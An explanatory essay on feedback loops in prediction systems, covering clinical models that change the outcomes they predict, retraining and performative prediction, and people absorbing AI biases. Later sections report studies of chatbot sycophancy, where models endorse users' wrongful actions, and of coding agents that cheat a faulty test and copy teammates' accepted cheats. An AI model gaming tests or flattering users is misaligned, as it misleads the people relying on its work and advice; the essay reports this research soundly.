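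An override's direction also determines whether it adds or removes data. If a loan officer refuses someone the model would have accepted, for example because of a court judgment over a debt, the lender never learns whether that person would have repaid, but it does find out if the officer accepts someone the model would have refused. The second kind of override is more useful because it can reveal mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden for longer, as it did when the German doctors found 20 cancers in scans the software had tagged normal.

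Staff have little reason to seek out cases that would test the system's predictions. A patrol in a supposedly quiet area will often find nothing, and a loan to a supposedly risky applicant will often go unpaid. A manager who judges staff by arrests or repayments will therefore discourage both. An organisation that wants this evidence has to ask for it, for instance by setting aside some cases for random checks, and accept that many will look like wasted effort.

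## How predictions change the outcomes they predict

In the urn model of policing, the prediction determined where the officer looked but did not change the amount of crime. Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions change the outcome itself, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model is doing any good. If a bank charges a borrower more because its model rates them as risky, the loan becomes harder to repay, and a default makes the model look right. A model that warns doctors about a patient looks wrong if they act on the warning and the patient recovers.

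### Self-fulfilling predictions

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. ECMO is scarce and has serious complications, so a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model built on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. For the next five years the hospital refuses ECMO to such patients, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model, the prediction falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital cannot tell, because nobody in this group receives it.

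Doctors can make self-fulfilling predictions without AI. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect severe brain damage and, after talking to his family, withdraw life support. This may well be a reasonable decision, but Hans dies whether or not the prognosis was right, so his doctors can't discover a mistake and learn from it.

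Some of these prognoses are probably wrong. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, cites cases in which doctors delayed withdrawing treatment so that the patient could donate organs, and the patient recovered well. It also cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who began with the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale had a good outcome six months later. This shows how uncertain early signs can be, although it is not an error rate, since doctors use much more than this score to make a prognosis.

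Withdrawing treatment also makes prognostic tests look more accurate than they are, as *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* warns. Suppose a test indicates that 100 patients won't recover, but ten of them would if kept on life support. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, none will recover and the test will appear to have been right every time.

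One safeguard is to delay irreversible decisions. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding to withdraw treatment. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus*, which covers prolonged seizures, recommends a predictor of a poor outcome only when the evidence for it is strong. The panel set this standard because it judged that most patients and families would consider a needless death far worse than a long period of uncertainty.

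### Self-defeating predictions

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors see the warning and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The hospital follows up the high-risk patients, and fewer of them come back.

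Retraining can turn this success into a failure. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The hospital then retrains the model on its latest records, in which only 10% of such patients deteriorated. If doctors treat anyone whose estimated risk is at least 20%, similar groups of 100 patients will fare as follows.

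| Model | Estimated risk | Do doctors treat? | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 10 |
| Retrained once | 10% | No | 40 |
| Retrained twice | 40% | Yes | 10 |

The retrained model's 10% is the correct risk for patients who receive treatment, but it is a mistake to use it for patients who have not yet been treated. A second retraining brings the warnings back, but only after 40 patients have deteriorated, and then the cycle starts again.

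If doctors had acted on only half of the original warnings, chosen at random, about 25 patients would have deteriorated. The retrained model would have kept issuing warnings, because 25% is above the threshold. Ignoring some warnings can therefore keep a model working, but here about 15 more patients would deteriorate each time than if doctors had acted on every warning.

In real records, it is hard to tell whether a model is succeeding or failing. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In the last year of data on one of them, readmissions may have been trending below the model's predictions. This could mean that care was improving or that the model no longer fitted the patients.

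The other model predicted suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. At first, it flagged 19 patients for every correct prediction in a typical month, but in February 2021 the number jumped, and it was typically 136 after that. This happened because the hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients, not because of feedback. In the original group, the number stayed at about 22.

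### When accuracy rises and patients do worse

The area under the curve, or AUC, is a common measure of how well a prediction model ranks patients by risk. The curve plots the share of patients with the outcome whom the model correctly flags against the share without it whom the model wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

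van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while its AUC rises. In their example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with good prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital now treats the patients who gain little and refuses those who would gain most.

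Suppose doctors used to treat everyone in two groups of 100 patients. The model marks the first group as poor prospects, so doctors stop treating those patients.

| | Survivors in first group | Survivors in second group | Total deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat everyone | 40 | 70 | 90 | 0.65 |
| Doctors treat only the second group | 20 | 70 | 110 | 0.75 |

To calculate the AUC, pair every survivor with every patient who died:

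AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Before: (70 × 60 + ½ × (40 × 60 + 70 × 30)) ÷ (110 × 90) = 0.65

After: (70 × 80 + ½ × (20 × 80 + 70 × 30)) ÷ (90 × 110) = 0.75

Twenty more people die, yet the model looks better because the gap between the groups has widened. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in settings like this, the AUC cannot fall if treatment helps everyone and doctors reserve it for patients with good prospects. This holds no matter how accurate the model was on the old records, so even a careful test before launch would not protect patients.

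The meaning of a change in AUC depends on whom doctors treat now and whom they treated before.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

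Radiotherapy is in the last row of the table and a deterioration warning is in the first, where a falling AUC is a good sign. "Harm" and "benefit" refer only to the outcome the model predicts, so the table leaves out the side effects that the hospital wanted to avoid. The proof also assumes that there are only two groups of patients and that the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody. Few hospitals meet those assumptions, so the table is more useful as a warning against taking AUC at face value than as a way to judge whether a particular model does harm or good. Still, in numerical experiments with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

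Another common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. The radiotherapy model fails this check after launch, since only 20% of the first group survive. But the deterioration warning fails too, because it predicted that 40% of patients would deteriorate and only 10% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after launch, it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients whose outcomes the change did not affect. So a model that improves treatment decisions must lose some calibration.

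If the patients and the rest of their care have not changed, survival below the forecast suggests that using the model does harm, and deterioration below the forecast suggests that it helps. Retraining hides this evidence by removing the error. A retrained radiotherapy model would predict survival of 20% and 70% for the two groups, and doctors would again refuse radiotherapy to the first group. The predictions would be exactly right, but 110 people would die instead of 90.

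These results also make it harder to interpret the independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which found that most of the model's alerts were false alarms. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that low accuracy after launch can be a sign that a model is helping. To tell whether this model was helping, researchers would need to know how often doctors acted on its alerts and whether doing so helped their patients.

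### Simulations of retraining in hospitals

Doctors act on only some warnings, and treatment works only some of the time. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this using the records of 130,000 intensive-care patients in New York and Boston. They trained a model to predict death and applied it to the next period's records. They then changed a fixed share of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if doctors had heeded the warnings and saved those patients. They retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process over ten periods.

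The study appeared in a medical journal in 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives its main results as losses relative to the original value. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag.

| What the simulated hospital did | Loss |
|---|---|
| Retrained a death-prediction model once | 9% to 39% of specificity |
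| Built a death-prediction model after using one for kidney injury | 8% to 15% of specificity |
| Used both models at the same time | 1% to 28% of effective accuracy |

The damage began at low levels of use. In one of the 2022 simulations, warnings saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted. Retraining the model once still cut its specificity from 44% to 27%, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 in every 100 survivors, and its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining.

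The loss is surprisingly large for so few changed records. One possible reason is that Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated safe died because doctors paid them less attention. They set every model to catch 90% of deaths, and catching deaths among apparently healthy patients requires flagging many more people. They report that retraining can do damage without any such neglect, but the size of the loss probably depends on the assumption.

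The kidney example shows that acting on one model's warnings can damage a model the hospital has not built yet. In the records for the new model, 404 of the 1,074 deaths had followed a kidney injury. When the kidney model's warnings were effective half of the time, they prevented 185 of those deaths. The records then showed these patients arriving with dangerous test results and surviving, so the new model learned that such results were less dangerous than they are without intervention.

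When doctors use two models at once, acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, which can make the other model's prediction out of date. Acting on 10% of correct warnings would invalidate 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions, and acting on 75% would invalidate 5,841. Vaid and colleagues therefore recommend issuing new predictions after every change in treatment, though this costs money because the hospital has to keep collecting data.

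They also tested two fixes for retraining. One added an input showing which patients had already had a prediction acted on, and the other excluded those patients. Neither fully restored performance. Models relied too heavily on the added input, and excluding patients removed many of the sickest, whose data are the most useful for training.

Not all of these losses represent harm to patients, because the researchers kept the changed outcomes in the data, so a patient saved by a warning could later count as a false alarm. The retrained models' tendency to underestimate risk is more worrying. Yet leaving a model alone is also risky, because patients and treatments change. During the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital had to switch off its sepsis alerts temporarily. Hospitals need to update models, but with data that show which outcomes the earlier predictions had changed.

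### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put the general problem into mathematical form. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, whichever model is in use. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model:

D(θ) = the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes when a model with parameters θ is in use

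The parameters θ (theta) are the numbers that define the model, such as the weight it gives to a patient's age. Retraining fits the next model to the data that the current one helped to produce:

next θ = the parameters with the lowest average error on D(current θ)

A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

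ε < γ ÷ β

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity, an upper limit on how far the data distribution moves for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- γ (gamma) is the minimum curvature of the error function. A high value means that the error rises steeply as the parameters move away from the best fit.
- β (beta) is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the error function changes when the data or the parameters change.

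If error rises steeply on either side of the best fit, a small shift in the data moves that fit only a little. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the distance. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

Medical models often break the condition because doctors act on thresholds. In the deterioration example, raising a patient's estimated risk from 19% to 21% moves the patient from no treatment to full treatment, and the true risk drops from 40% to 10%. A tiny change in the model causes a large change in the data, so no value of ε is high enough. This is why the retrained models alternate for ever.

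A model may become stable and still be bad. The ECMO model that predicts 0% survival is stable because nobody in the group gets ECMO and nobody survives, which matches the prediction. The retrained radiotherapy model is another example.

A stable model need not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to loans. Suppose 60% of a group would repay if the bank forecast 50%, and each point added to the forecast raises actual repayment by a quarter of a point. The stable forecast is 63.3%, because 63.3% of the group repay when the bank forecasts that rate. But a forecast of 70%, after which 65% repay, has a slightly lower average squared error (0.230 against 0.232). The exaggerated forecast raises the repayment rate, and repayment is easier to predict when the rate is closer to 100%.

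In this group, the exaggeration helps borrowers. In a group where only 40% would otherwise repay, the forecast with the lowest error would be 30%, and it would reduce repayment to 35%. An organisation that minimises error could therefore make vulnerable people worse off, even if it accounts for its own influence.

### Newer results on retraining

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a stable model becomes extremely hard almost as soon as εβ/γ passes 1, the point at which the model's influence is too strong for the original condition. The problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, in games with many possible strategies. Computer scientists do not expect a fast general method for that.

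Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by letting an organisation choose at random among several models. They prove that many standard learning methods produce a stable mixture, however people respond to the predictions. In a stable mixture, no single model would have had a lower error on the data the mixture produced. The result covers thresholds, such as those schools use to decide which students get extra help to graduate.

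The proof originally required an organisation to try out a great many models, which is impractical for one that can launch only a few a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) greatly reduces the number of launches needed when the organisation wants a precise answer. But models with more parameters still need more launches, and one with hundreds of parameters could need hundreds.

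A stable mixture can also be bad for patients. In the deterioration example, the only stable mixture consists of models that estimate the risk at almost exactly 20%, two-thirds of them just above the threshold and one-third just below. Two-thirds of patients would get treatment, and 10% of them would deteriorate, as would 40% of the untreated patients. Overall, 20% of patients would deteriorate, which matches the forecast but is twice as many as if the hospital had kept its original model.

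Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about ordinary retraining. Hardt assumes that each outcome has a part that does not depend on the model, such as a video's quality, and a part that does, such as the extra viewing a video gets because a website promotes it. In the simplest version:

next prediction = (stable signal + b × current prediction) ÷ (1 + d)

Here *b* is the strength of the model's influence and *d* is a penalty that the developer adds to discourage extreme predictions. With a signal of 1, *b* = 2 and no penalty, predictions that start at 1 grow without limit, to 3, 7, 15 and so on. With *d* = 3, they fall to 0.75, then 0.625, and settle at 0.5. The predictions are the wrong size, but if the model influences every video equally, they still put the videos in the right order of quality.

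Developers can also measure the influence by comparing the predictions of three successive models. Without a penalty, the predictions rise by 2 and then by 4, so *b* = 4/2 = 2. This method doesn't work if the environment changes between rounds.

Hardt's result suits recommendations better than medicine. Hardt shows that when a model's influence varies from case to case, its settled predictions may not match the stable signal. Treatments help some patients more than others, so a medical model could settle and still rank patients wrongly. The stable signal could also include past neglect of a group, in which case retraining would preserve it.

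### Predicting what treatment would change

A doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know how much difference treatment would make, which requires a prediction for each option. The radiotherapy model doesn't estimate that difference. Suppose 65 patients in the second group would survive without radiotherapy.

| | Survivors with treatment | Survivors without treatment | Lives saved by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
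| First group | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Second group | 70 | 65 | 5 |

If the hospital can treat only 100 people, it should choose the first group, which the original model ranked last. A total of 105 people would survive, compared with 90 under the original model. The same approach would stop the deterioration model from turning off its own warnings, because the model would learn two risks, 40% without treatment and 10% with it.

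Balcarcel and colleagues call this approach prediction under intervention. It works best with data from randomised trials. In ordinary records, doctors may have given a treatment to patients who already looked stronger, which makes the treatment seem more effective than it is. Statistical methods can adjust for recorded differences between patients, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient was frail. They also provide little information about how treatment would affect a group that nobody has treated, such as the transplant patients refused ECMO.

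This approach also requires a hospital to record what happened between the prediction and the outcome. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, separate four facts:

- whether the model's recommendation entered the doctor's decision;
- what the doctor decided;
- which treatment the patient received;
- what happened to the patient.

Hospitals often record which treatment a patient received but not how that decision was made. If a model recommended a drug and the patient did not get it, the doctor may have disagreed, the patient may have refused or the drug may have run out. If the patient did get it, the doctor might have prescribed it without the recommendation. A risk score in the database also does not prove that anyone saw it in time to act on it.

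An overall rate of agreement with the model can mislead too. Doctors at two hospitals might both follow 80% of recommendations, but override the model mainly for low-risk patients at one hospital and high-risk patients at the other. Yang and colleagues therefore compare whole strategies by their expected effect on patients. For example, they compare care in which doctors may change the model's recommendations with care in which they must follow them. This measures the value of giving doctors the final say by its effect on survival or complications, rather than by the number of correct answers.

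These records would also help with later retraining. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking which patients a prediction has affected. Without that tracking, a hospital that wants data unaffected by predictions may have to discard the records of every patient the model ever flagged.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend judging the model itself with a cluster-randomised trial, in which some doctors or hospitals get the model and others do not. In such a trial of the radiotherapy model, there would be 110 deaths with the model and 90 without it, however good its AUC. But trials are expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that one can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A hospital that can't run a trial can compare outcomes before and after launch, especially in groups whose treatment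 the model changed, but other changes in care over the same period may make the comparison misleading.

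## How people and AI amplify each other's errors

Working with an AI can change a person's judgment even on cases where the AI gives no advice. If that person's decisions become training data, the next AI will learn from judgments the previous one helped shape. An AI may exaggerate a slight bias (a systematic error in one direction) in its training data, and people who work with it may then become more biased themselves.

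### The face experiment

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested both steps in experiments with 1,401 people. In the first experiment, 50 people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second each, and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time. The bias was strongest in the first block of trials and mostly faded with practice.

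The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of them more sad. It classified 65.33% as more sad.

Another 50 people then did the task. Working alone on 150 sets, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own, which they did in about a third of disagreements. The share of "more sad" among their first answers rose to 56.3% on average and 61.44% in the last block. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they must have learned the bias from earlier sets.

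In a human-only version, a group of people replaced the network. After studying the first group's answers, they judged 54.8% of new sets to be more sad, barely adding to the bias. In two more versions, the researchers misled participants about whether the answers they saw came from an AI or a person.

| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" among their first answers | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
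|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% in the first block, 61.4% in the last | 32.7% |
| AI | Person | 50.5% in the first block, 55.3% in the last | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 49.0% in the first block, 54.6% in the last | 31.8% |
| People | Person | 51.5% on average, with no clear trend | 11.3% |

People were almost three times as likely to defer to human answers if they thought an AI had produced them. The AI's actual answers also had a separate effect, probably because they were more one-sided and consistent than people's.

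Nobody retrained the network on the last group's answers, so the experiment shows each step of the loop separately but not how far the bias would grow over several rounds.

### Why the network exaggerated the bias

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. To check, they trained it on four sets of labels. In the table, bias is the number of percentage points by which "more sad" exceeds 50%.

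| Labels used in training | Share of labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct labels with a few switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random labels with slightly more "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

When nearly all the labels are correct, the faces predict them well, and a network that answered "more sad" too often would lose accuracy. When the labels are random, the faces predict nothing. The only pattern left is that 53% of the labels are "more sad", and the way to match the most labels is to give that answer every time:

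always answering "more sad" matches 53% of labels

answering "more sad" at random 53% of the time matches 0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 50.2%

People's answers fell between these extremes. The network could learn something from the faces, but when the faces didn't clearly indicate either answer, it did better by leaning towards "more sad".

The same could happen in a benefits office. Suppose officers label 55% of claims with irregular cash deposits suspicious, with no consistent reason for which ones they pick. A model trained to match their verdicts as often as possible would label all of these claims suspicious, although no officer is that harsh. If the model gave a 55% probability instead of a verdict, it would not exaggerate the officers' leaning, but the exaggeration would return if the office investigated every claim above 50%.

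This part of the study is the most likely to apply at work, because it depends on how models learn from inconsistent answers, and experts often disagree about hard cases.

### Accurate advice and generated images

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving from left to right. Each person worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always right, one was about 25 points too high on average, and the third made random errors as large as the second one's. Before seeing the algorithm's estimate, participants gave their own and decided how much weight to give the algorithm's.

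With the biased algorithm, people's average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. This is small compared with the algorithm's own error, but a separate group who used only that algorithm, and for longer, overestimated by 5.0 points on average. With the accurate algorithm, the average size of people's errors fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The algorithm with random errors did not make people significantly more biased.

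An AI can therefore teach people to judge better or worse, but they may not notice which is happening. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about the same size.

In a third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the images showed white men. Participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and sexes and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

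Brief exposure to generated images can therefore shift a stereotype, at least for a few minutes. The result is weaker evidence about hiring, because participants were guessing who fitted a job title and knew nothing about anyone's qualifications.

### Do the errors outlast the AI?

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the learned bias lasts. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had already looked at what happens when the AI is switched off. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue image had more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave correct suggestions for every type of image except one, which it always got wrong. People without the AI found even those images easy. The table shows how often people misjudged them in two of the experiments.

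| | With the AI | After it was switched off | People who had not used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 participants | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 197 participants | 37% | 33% | 7% |

Former users also made the same error on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the first of these experiments, they followed the AI's old pattern on an average of 2.9 out of 5 such images, compared with 2.2 for people who had never used it.

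Half of the 197 participants worked alone first and then with the AI. They misjudged 7% of the difficult images on their own and 37% with the AI, so doing the task well unaided did not protect them. Noticing the AI's errors did not reliably protect people either, since 81% of participants in that experiment realised that it made mistakes.

The participants were students and people recruited online. They took the unaided test minutes after the AI was switched off, so it is unclear whether the errors would have lasted until the next day. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned a wrong rule or needed time to start looking carefully again. The results for the new images favour the first explanation, because people who had only stopped paying attention would have had no reason to err in the same direction as the AI.

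### Evidence closer to professional work

A laboratory task like the face experiment probably makes people unusually easy to influence. Participants had only half a second to look at 12 faces and little else to go on, whereas a benefits officer can reread a file or phone the claimant. But professionals also handle ambiguous cases and often never learn whether they were right.

Training and experience seem to give only partial protection, since wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points after incorrect feedback. These studies measured the immediate effect of advice, so they can't show whether people later made the same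 errors without the AI.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes experiments with a more realistic decision, hiring, in which participants who worked with a moderately biased system matched its racial preferences almost exactly. The paper also points out that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, a bias they are unlikely to have learned from human data. An employer who lets a model rank applications could therefore favour applicants who used a model to write theirs, and recruiters might come to see the style of model-written text as a sign of quality.

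There is little evidence from real workplaces. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model used. This suggests that professionals can learn from a model without trying, but a case study of one group can't show how common that is.

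Evidence from forecasting, however, gives a good reason not to assume that an AI's errors spread to everyone who has access to it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of language models with those of human forecasters across categories of question. Before ChatGPT appeared, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models had apparently inherited errors that people were already making. If forecasters had since been absorbing the models' errors, the correlation should have stayed high, but it fell to −0.28. The mix of questions may also have changed, so the fall doesn't prove that forecasters resisted the models' influence.

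Human and AI biases can also cancel out. *Beyond Isolation* (von Felten, 2025) uses the term "compound human-AI bias" both for biases that amplify each other and for those that cancel out. An officer who is too suspicious might make better decisions with a model that is too lenient. An organisation can find this out only by measuring the combined result, because testing the officer and the model separately would show only their individual biases.

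### AI that agrees with its users

An AI can also strengthen a person's error by agreeing with it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much "sycophancy".

The reasoning about noisy labels may apply here too. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers and prefer the more agreeable one 55% of the time. A model trained hard enough to produce the answer raters are more likely to prefer could end up almost always agreeing.

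Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common such agreement is and how it affects people. They gave 11 models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of behaviour. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer in 51% of the 2,000 online forum posts in the set where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of actions involving such things as deception, irresponsibility or self-harm.

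The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Compared with people whose chatbot criticised them, those whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They were also 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again.

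Participants trusted a reply less when they were told an AI had written it than when they thought a person had, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Making the replies less warm and human-like did not reduce their influence either. Some participants described the agreeable AI as "objective" or "fair", although it had only repeated their own view. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may partly explain why participants felt less need to apologise.

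These experiments have no neutral comparison because people often took neutral replies as approval, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions after a single exchange, so they can't show whether months of agreement would make someone steadily more stubborn or whether the person would get used to the flattery and discount it.

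The evidence for the feedback loop through training is also incomplete. People rated agreeable replies as higher quality, so training on such ratings would probably make a model more agreeable. The researchers think this has likely happened already, but they did not train a model to test it.

Longer studies are rare. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week randomised study of 981 chatbot users. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more. The study also did not measure whether participants' judgment got worse.

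Professionals can get misleading agreement too. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician who mentions a suspected diagnosis can steer a model towards it. If the model then agrees confidently, its answer looks like an independent second opinion even though it partly reflects the clinician's own suggestion.

### Errors that spread among AI agents

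AI agents that share their work can pick up errors from each other without retraining. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. They could report the fault or submit honest work that failed, but some broke the rules to pass the test. The table shows results for the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments.

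| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The "accepted" label seems to have encouraged cheating partly by suggesting that it was allowed. Even without seeing a cheat, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. But agents that saw a cheat could also learn from it how to pass a test that no honest attempt had passed, which may be why some copied the cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it.

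Cheating also carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared with the conversation. An organisation can restart an agent, but it cannot reset a radiologist who has spent a year working with a biased system.

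In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more likely to copy than a GPT model, so a company shouldn't assume one developer's agents are always safer.

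Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often one would appear in ordinary work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which misbehaviour seemed to spread between agents, though they may already have been inclined to cheat.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Asking people to judge each case before they see the AI's advice does not solve this problem. Participants in the face and dot experiments always judged first, but they still learned the AI's bias from earlier cases. The oral radiology paper suggests that the clinician and the model should each record a judgment before exchanging views. This should at least stop the clinician from steering the model, but nobody has tested it.

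Warnings help somewhat. Vicente and Matute repeated their tissue task with 175 students and told some of them how reliable the AI was.

| What students were told | Errors on the misleading images, with the AI | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |

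The first two messages contain the same information, but only the group told about errors did significantly better than the group told nothing, and only in the second half of the trials with the AI. In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors from about 30% to 17% while people worked with the AI, and from about 28% to 14% afterwards.

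In the first experiment, the warnings did not make students noticeably worse on the images the AI got right. Those images were easy to judge unaided, so the result may not hold for difficult work. In a third experiment, people who had received the warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without the AI. The warnings also had no significant effect on how people classified the ambiguous new images. Students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, fairly close to the actual 17%, but still followed its bad advice. They could not identify the wrong recommendations from an overall error rate.

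Warning AI agents about a cheat works better before the system accepts it. In Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate warned them about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the system had already marked the cheat as accepted. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. A manager who finds that accepted work is bad should therefore correct the shared record quickly, though this probably won't undo all the damage. Deleting the cheat from the record might work better, but Vaid did not test this.

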